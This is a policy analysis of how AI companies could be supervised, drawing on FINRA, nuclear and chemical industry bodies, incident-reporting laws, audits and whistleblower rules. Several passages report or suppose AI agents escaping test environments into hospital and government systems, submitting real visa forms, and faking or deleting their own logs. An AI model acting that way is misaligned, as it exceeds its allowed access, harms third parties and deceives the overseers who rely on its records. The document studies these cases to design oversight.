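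A custodian with no stake in the outcome seems most important when a report could hurt the person who makes it. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the FAA, and NASA solved that problem by collecting the reports itself. INPO shows that a body run by its members can also get frank information, at least when it keeps the details from the public. But it didn't produce candour towards outsiders, which is part of the Forum's mandate.

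Protecting those who report works best when there are also consequences for those who don't. The aviation scheme does both, since a pilot gets immunity only by filing a report. Nuclear operators get confidentiality, but INPO may tell the regulator about a problem they hide. The 2015 cybersecurity act offers only protection. The Forum's agreement also gives its members confidentiality, and the Forum has announced no penalty for a member that shares nothing.

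Outsiders could judge the chemical industry only because companies had to report their emissions to the government, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Without those figures, the program might still look like a success. Laws that require AI companies to report incidents could provide a similar check on the Forum, if the government publishes enough of what it receives.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

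The Forum has six members, compared with 22 in INPO and about 180 in the chemical association. A small group has some advantages. Free riding is easier to spot, and a very large company may find it worthwhile to protect the industry's reputation even if others do nothing. King and Lenox found that large, well-known chemical companies were more likely to join. But reports are harder to keep anonymous in a small group.

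AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear operators did. When INPO was founded, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a plant owner in Ohio lost few customers by helping a Florida company run its plant better. An AI company that explains how it fixed a weakness may help a rival release a competing model sooner. AI companies can still share information, as their cooperation against Chinese copying suggests, but competition makes them less willing to share the most valuable information.

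There is no agreed measure of AI safety either. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and regulators can measure a chemical plant's emissions. A developer can report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but that rate depends on which requests the testers tried and how persistent they were. Two companies could report the same rate even if one's model was far more dangerous. Peer pressure is weaker when nobody can confidently identify the worst performer, and insurers would struggle to set premiums.

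The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI may be how much one company's accident hurts the others. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear operator had to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. OpenAI's trouble over Hugging Face, by contrast, may have helped its rivals by making their products look safer. A much worse accident could hurt them too, if governments responded by restricting every frontier model.

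A shared threat might not be enough to change how companies behave. The Bhopal disaster damaged the whole chemical industry, yet members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than other companies. King and Lenox suggest that this was because the companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion without cutting pollution faster. Nuclear operators had the same temptation, but a regulator could shut them down.

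## Industry self-regulation under a government supervisor

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could inspect its members, embarrass them and refer them to the regulator, but it couldn't punish them itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, has much more power. It can fine or expel a brokerage firm, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have modeled their planned AI standards body on FINRA, but their version would reportedly have no government supervisor.

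### Three forms of self-regulation

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. People also use "self-regulation" for weaker arrangements, so it helps to separate three forms:

- A club without sanctions sets standards and relies on its members to follow them. Responsible Care worked this way in its early years, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalties either.
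- A private rule-maker with sanctions can punish members because they have signed a contract that allows it. Most big British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which can order corrections and impose fines of up to £1 million. The Guardian and the Financial Times chose not to join.
- A supervised self-regulator also has sanctions, but the law makes firms belong to it, and a public agency approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA is the best-known example.

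The difference matters most when a firm dislikes what the body asks for. A member of a club can ignore the request. A firm bound by contract can refuse to renew it, and a firm that expects trouble may never sign. But an American broker that left FINRA would have to stop selling shares to the public.

### How FINRA works

Congress passed a law in 1938 that let brokers form national associations under federal supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) was formed in 2007, when the main association, the National Association of Securities Dealers, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

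A new US brokerage that wants to sell shares to the public must register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. Before admitting the firm, FINRA reviews its finances, owners and plans for supervising staff. The firm's brokers must also pass exams.

FINRA writes the rules its member firms must follow, but it has to file any change with the SEC. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment and normally has 45 days to decide, but can extend this to 240. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

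FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors, who have no ties to the industry, than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three to represent small firms, one to represent mid-sized firms and three to represent large firms. The Ohio firm therefore has some say, but it can't rely on its allies in the industry to control the board.

Once in business, a firm that concludes it has broken securities law in a serious or widespread way has 30 days to tell FINRA. The deadline also applies if the firm reasonably *should* have reached that conclusion, so it can't escape the deadline by choosing not to investigate. A similar rule for AI would help in cases like those from 2026 in which outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had been slow to notice an incident or slow to admit it.

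In addition to collecting these reports, FINRA regularly sends examiners to firms, and they can demand documents and testimony. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

If the examiners find a serious breach and the firm won't settle, the case goes to a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people who usually come from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council whose members mostly come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

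The SEC also sees what FINRA does in cases that nobody appeals, because FINRA must notify it of final penalties and SEC staff can inspect FINRA's records. The public can look up a broker's disciplinary history in a free database called BrokerCheck. But FINRA keeps its reports on individual examinations confidential, so outsiders don't see everything the examiners found, even in this fairly open system.

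### FINRA's record and its critics

FINRA does punish large members. In 2021, it imposed its largest penalty up to then, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation, partly over outages that had locked customers out during a turbulent market.

Its predecessor showed why such a body needs a supervisor. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference.

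NASD was supposed to police those dealers, but in 1996 the SEC found that it had failed to do so and that the dealers had too much influence over its work. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. The public governors whom FINRA's admirers point to are partly a result of this scandal. The SEC could force the change, and the economists had helped expose the problem because they could get the price data without asking NASD.

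Supervision didn't prevent later failures. Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on NASD's board, ran an enormous fraud until 2008 while FINRA and the SEC oversaw parts of his business. FINRA's examiners looked at his brokerage, but the fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. The SEC had that power and had received detailed warnings from an outside analyst for years. A frontier AI body could have a similar gap if its rules covered released models but not the ones a company uses internally.

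*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's BrokerCheck records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA had left many repeat offenders in the business. But economists could measure the problem because FINRA had published the records, and nobody could do a similar study of AI companies today.

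FINRA also has critics who think it is too powerful. Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority: Not Self-Regulation After All* (2015) that FINRA had stopped being a real self-regulator without becoming as accountable as a government agency. For example, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it. Her complaint is almost the opposite of the one about Nasdaq. Adding public governors makes a body less dependent on its members, but voters still can't remove those governors.

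Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, turned that complaint into a constitutional challenge. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine expelled over its fees and its handling of customers' money. FINRA then accused the firm of disobeying an order to stop, and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued in 2023, arguing that a private body couldn't have this much government power.

The dispute was about timing. A firm that appeals a fine to the SEC normally doesn't have to pay while it waits, but an expulsion can take effect immediately. Even if the SEC later ruled in Alpine's favour, the firm might already have lost all its customers. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine through the fast proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking a review had run out. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress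 can give a private body some government power only if a government agency keeps control.

The ruling was narrow and preliminary. It let the proceeding itself continue and didn't declare FINRA unconstitutional, though one of the three judges would have gone further in Alpine's favour. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

The *Alpine* ruling suggests that if Congress gave an AI body the power to block a model's release, a government agency might have to review the decision before the block took effect. That review could take too long if the danger was urgent, so the law might have to let the agency itself order a short delay while the private body's experts completed their work.

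### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the AI body came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, he proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory body like FINRA, according to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and plans to spend more time on policy. He still chairs Google DeepMind, so he has a stake in the outcome.

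The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. In late September, The Information described a body without government oversight. According to Stan's account of that report, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The lack of a supervisor therefore doesn't prove that the companies wanted to avoid one.

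By the same account, as Prothom Alo retells it, the three companies wanted the body to turn their existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. They hadn't decided whether it would also run the tests. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as possible chief executives.

As of early December 2026, the companies had not publicly announced that the body had launched, and much of the right-hand column below could change.

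| | FINRA | Planned AI body, from public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The law makes almost all brokers join | None reported |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None planned, after the federal version stalled |
| Board | More public governors than industry governors | Undisclosed |
| Funding | Mainly fees from the industry, plus fines | Undisclosed (Hassabis proposed mostly industry money) |
| Testing or inspection | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Undecided whether it will test models |
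| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Undisclosed |
| Duty to tell the government | Must notify the SEC of final penalties and open its records to it | None reported |
| Publication | Disciplinary records are public, examination reports are not | Undisclosed |

The proposed AI body would probably resemble FINRA most in its funding. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. FINRA shows that an industry can fund a body that punishes its members. But a broker can't stop paying FINRA and keep operating as before, whereas an AI company could presumably leave a voluntary body after a bad result.

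Without legal power, the body could still impose fines by contract, but they would have to be large. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200 million by releasing a model on time instead of delaying it to fix a danger. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone will discover the test result it hid, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make hiding it unprofitable. No company is likely to sign such a contract. A higher chance of detection would lower the necessary fine, which is a good reason for the body to run its own tests.

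Customers and insurers might supply some of the missing pressure. If hospitals and banks refused to buy models without the body's certificate, companies that left the body would lose those sales. But this works only if the certificate is hard to get and depends on test results, unlike the certificates chemical companies obtained under Responsible Care.

Even a body that cannot impose penalties could help by publishing a list of required tests and the names of the companies that have run them. Like the public register of tests suggested earlier, this would make it harder for a company to stay silent about a bad result.

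### Arguments for and against the plan

Hassabis's main argument is about expertise. Testing a frontier model takes scarce researchers and a lot of computing power, and people involved in the plan reportedly doubt that CAISI, the government's testing office, has enough of either. That is a serious argument for a well-funded testing body, but not for letting that body also decide what to tell the government. Congress could instead fund CAISI through a fee on developers, much as the SEC collects fees from the industry it regulates.

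Supporters also say that industry standards can keep up with the technology. National Law Review warns that government rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date, and suggests requiring companies to show that qualified outsiders have tested their controls. The SEC's 240 days would be a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. But a supervisor could approve only the body's general rules in advance, let the body's experts update technical details such as individual tests, and keep the power to strike out those details later.

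Amodei argues that a company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the dangerous ability then reaches the public anyway. A common standard removes some of the pressure to release. This benefit is the hardest to get by other means short of a law, but it depends on every leading developer joining. Reports name only three founders, and three companies can't hold back Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer.

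Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to this coordination, and in a post on 13 September he accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with those companies, but his questions are the right ones to ask about any standards body. FINRA reserves board seats for small firms so that they can participate. The AI companies could do the same, and could add seats for civil society.

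Other critics doubt that the industry can police itself. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called a White House plan to oversee testing before release "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). He was talking about an earlier proposal, but the objection applies at least as well to a body with no government role.

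These criticisms are convincing against the version that The Information described, but weaker against a body with federal oversight like FINRA's, which the companies reportedly wanted at first. Hassabis said at a Buckingham Palace event in December that some deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". He was praising a separate set of voluntary principles, but his remark would be hard to reconcile with a standards body that only AI companies controlled.

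### The White House accord

While the standards body remained a plan, the same three companies signed a different agreement in public. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control and audit:

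1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
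4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's agents have broken out of their test environment and entered a hospital's network. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the hospital, CAISI or the public, though other laws might.

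Sending the report to the board is better than sending it only to the managers whose work it criticises, because a director may have less to lose from a delayed launch than the executive in charge of it. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect them. "Independent" here probably means independent of management but not of the company.

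Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. National Law Review points out that it names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties for breaking it. It also doesn't define the auditors' qualifications or what they have to test. In terms of the three forms of self-regulation, the accord is a club without sanctions, although the president's signature may make a public breach more embarrassing.

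In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, partly because it says that turning its measures into law over time may make sense. He writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, and he too thinks the accord leaves questions unanswered. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the Center for AI Safety was less impressed by the four layers, which didn't seem to go much further than what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

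Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up in October, has described a stronger version. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would bring the accord closer to FINRA's arrangement, but officials would need a legal right to see the audit reports, which the accord doesn't give them.

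So far the government has negotiated deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would put the internal controls in place, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Each company could presumably set its own minimum. Auditors can only check a company against a standard, so a clean report means little if the company wrote an easy standard for itself.

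The signatories may want the Frontier Model Forum to help with this. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, they agreed in December to coordinate their efforts through the Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the Forum's role. If the report is right, companies would write the standards for their own auditors through a body whose board they control. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but weren't on the Forum's list of members in May, so their role is unclear.

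### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Amodei had acknowledged that an agreement between companies to slow down could break antitrust law, and had asked for protection from it. The Center for AI Safety thinks the commitment to meet could be the most important part of the accord because it might provide that protection.

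His worry was realistic, because a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The claim is unproven, and four executives publicly agreeing that AI should slow down does not amount to a deal between four companies.

The main law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against the harm to competition, since a shared standard can make products safer and easier to compare. They are much harsher on rivals who agree to produce less or to keep products off the market. A shared method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen therefore carries fairly little legal risk, but a promise among three companies not to release a new model before June is legally very risky, even if all three sincerely fear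 what the models can do.

AI companies that agree to a general slowdown may violate antitrust law, even if their aim is safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that only Congress can make an exception for cases where competition itself is the danger. The AI companies would have to explain why their case was different.

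Companies can also break the law by using standards against a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire safety code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code, paid their fees, and had them vote against plastic pipes at its annual meeting. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield one of the steel pipe makers from antitrust liability. A company like Cohere might bring a similar case over an AI standard that only an industry body's founders could afford to meet.

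The accord probably doesn't protect anyone from this. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court said that such approval gave no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised it. Trump's signature may make his Justice Department reluctant to sue over the meetings, but it probably wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a later administration.

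A government supervisor could give the companies more protection from antitrust suits. In 1963, the Supreme Court let two Texas brokers sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had cut off their private wires to its members without a hearing or an explanation. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975, the court rejected an antitrust case over the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it. Lawyers can disagree about how far these cases would extend to AI, but an unsupervised standards body would be closer to the exchange's position in the 1963 case.

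The companies can reduce their antitrust risk without a new law by agreeing only on how to test and letting each company decide what to release. They could also publish the standards and let smaller developers help write them. A 2004 law gives some protection to standards bodies that are open and balanced and have an appeals process, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. None of this would allow the joint slowdown that Amodei wants. Congress would have to pass an antitrust exemption or a law that imposed the same delay on all the companies.

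## Legal duties to report and outside checks

An AI company can leave a voluntary standards body or tell the Frontier Model Forum very little, but it can't lawfully ignore a duty to report. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to an authority. Outsiders can also learn about a hidden danger from auditors, employees, investigators or a public register. These laws and outside sources reduce the need to rely on industry bodies, but a determined company could still hide a good deal.

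### The reporting laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act creates a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it had only the act's vaguer wording to follow.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
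|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
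| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the act, 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
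| Publication | Anonymous yearly totals; individual reports are exempt from public records requests | Yearly reports by the new office | None required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under these laws, neither a company's managers nor the Forum's board can lawfully keep a reportable incident from the authorities. But the company is still the first to judge whether an event meets the definition, and the definitions are narrow. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no break-out by an AI agent so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

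SB 53 is narrow partly because California lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents so that it covers only cases of physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI's leaders opposed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they now want SB 53 strengthened. Their support is more persuasive than most corporate support for regulation, because a stronger law might have covered OpenAI's own conduct in July.

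The American fines are small too. In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain $200 million by hiding a test result and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine would add an expected cost of only $250,000. For a company with $40 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, an expected cost of $300 million at the same odds. That would make hiding the result unprofitable if the European Commission were willing to impose the maximum.

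A law can also fix simpler problems, for example by naming the office that companies must report to. Fischer and Presta note that when OpenAI finally told the Australian government that its agent had been inside the Medicare portal, it emailed a general public inbox.

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally every three months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. Of these laws, this requirement comes closest to covering the developer in the opening example, which found a dangerous hacking ability in an unreleased model. However, the office may learn of that ability up to three months later, from a confidential summary that the company wrote itself.

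The law also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks. In the models described earlier, this moves a company from cheap talk towards the case where it can stay silent but can't safely lie.

### One incident under all three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer finds that one of its agents left a test environment, entered a Lyon hospital's computers and copied staff passwords. No patients were harmed, but the agent deleted the part of its log that recorded these actions.

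In California, loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The deleted log might count as deceiving the developer, but only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test wasn't designed to provoke that behaviour. A company that wanted to stay quiet could plausibly decide that the event doesn't qualify in either California or New York.

In the EU, stolen passwords may not meet the act's definition of a serious incident. The code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory should report by 6 March. But the act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company testing an unreleased model could argue that it had no duty to report.

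If the agent also crashed the hospital's scheduling system, and a patient suffered lasting harm because her operation was late, all three laws would probably apply. New York's deadline would be 4 March. California's would be 16 March, or within 24 hours if patients were still in imminent danger. Europe's five-day deadline for a breach would still apply, but it would fall to two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible.

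New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so a slow internal investigation may postpone it. FINRA's rule for brokers avoids this because its deadline can also run from when the firm reasonably should have concluded that it had something to report.

The required reports can contain little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. New York asks for the same four things, according to IRMI, an insurance research institute. A company could comply without mentioning, for example, that the AI agent involved had tried to escape twice the week before.

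The Hugging Face attack tested these laws. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, because the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. Still, the Forum, which publishes its members' accounts, has no comparable power to reject one as incomplete.

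GovAI recommends extending the laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Either change might have covered what OpenAI saw on 4 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Better tracing would help victims such as Hugging Face even if the developer said nothing, though a capable agent might learn to remove the identifying marks.

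### The White House's reporting mandate

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report break-outs. The White House tried to address this in October 2026, after an incident involving Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

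The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately, as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But its statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

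By November the task force was instead urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that they would report serious ones, according to an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg story. An official said that the standards that agencies had used for taking action against companies might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. The Forum makes a similar argument.

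### Do mandatory reports discourage voluntary ones?

The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. This concern is reasonable, and lawmakers can do a lot to address it while keeping reporting mandatory.

Lawmakers can keep companies' reports confidential, as California does by exempting them from public records requests. They can also limit how the government uses the reports. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against essential infrastructure generally bars regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone, and keeps the report out of lawsuits. GovAI suggests pilot schemes that offer a safe harbour (protection from some penalties) in return for early and candid reports.

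These protections work best when they cover the report but not the incident itself. The patient in Lyon should still be able to sue the developer using evidence from the hospital. If a safe harbour blocked her claim, she could lose compensation because the company reported the incident. A company that hides an incident shouldn't get any protection, just as pilots get immunity only if they file a report.

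More specifically, the Forum worries that merely joining a discussion could trigger a duty to report. A law could specify that warning another developer does not count as an admission or start a deadline. The deadline would run from when the company itself learned of the incident, so it would gain nothing by staying out of the discussion.

There is little evidence yet on whether reporting laws discourage sharing. SB 53 had been in force for over a month when the Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. That suggests the law hadn't stopped them from sharing, but the law covers so few incidents that they probably had little reason to fear it.

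### Who hires the auditor

A reporting duty depends on the company noticing a problem and admitting it, whereas an auditor can look for problems the company missed or left out. Illinois was the first state to require audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from 2028.

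An early version of California's SB 53 required annual audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois auditor must have access to all the materials it needs, follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and have suitable experience. Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the report.

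That is much better than the White House accord, which sends auditors' reports only to a committee of the company's board. But the developer chooses and pays the Illinois auditor, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Even an auditor who owns no shares in the company may be lenient to keep the contract. The audit also measures the company against its own safety framework, so it has the same problem of easy standards as the accord.

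Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who hires the auditor. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a system in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

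An AI audit is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, and few organisations can do one. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if only three were qualified. But a state could still collect the audit fees itself and stop companies from quietly dismissing auditors. American securities rules already do something similar for dismissals. A listed company that changes its accountant must announce it and disclose any recent disagreement, and the outgoing accountant must say publicly whether it agrees with the company's statement.

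Other proposals give the auditor different employers and different duties:

| Arrangement | Who hires or appoints the checker | What the government learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The audit report | A summary and a redacted report |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
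| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Unclear, but evaluators must register with the Commerce Department | Any imminent serious risk, within 72 hours | Public reports on new models, written by the developer |
| Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department | The centre's assessment | Probably little, because the tests are classified |

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see abandoned tests and internal messages that never reach a yearly auditor. But their access depends on the company's permission, and there is little public information so far about whether they can publish without its approval, warn a government or keep their access after a critical report. No obvious record of their findings has appeared yet.

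The closest thing to a first result is an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, carried out by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. An invited evaluator can therefore publish embarrassing findings. However, GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered, and the company under investigation can help set that scope.

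Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state laws on reporting and outside evaluation. A company benefits from having to follow one federal law instead of several state ones, whether or not the bill improves safety.

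Another option is to use assessors who receive no money from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified tests of hacking ability. At present the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres have no stake in how a particular developer's model scores, but they depend on the Defense Department, which has its own reasons to want powerful models.

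California legislators have considered two further designs. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a good reason to volunteer, but if several certifiers compete for their fees, developers may choose the least demanding one. AB 1405 proposed a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help with careless or dishonest auditors, but much less when an honest auditor was never shown the bad result.

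### Employees who report their own company

An engineer may know about a bad test result months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

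This part of SB 53 may not protect a product engineer at OpenAI who comes across a hidden test result, because her job doesn't involve safety. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reports a crime or a breach of regulations. Her legal protection would be weaker still if she gave the result to a journalist.

Illinois has its own confidential reporting channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU goes further in some respects. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can go public if an authority fails to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive only protects people who report a breach of the law, and a company can legally withhold a good deal of information.

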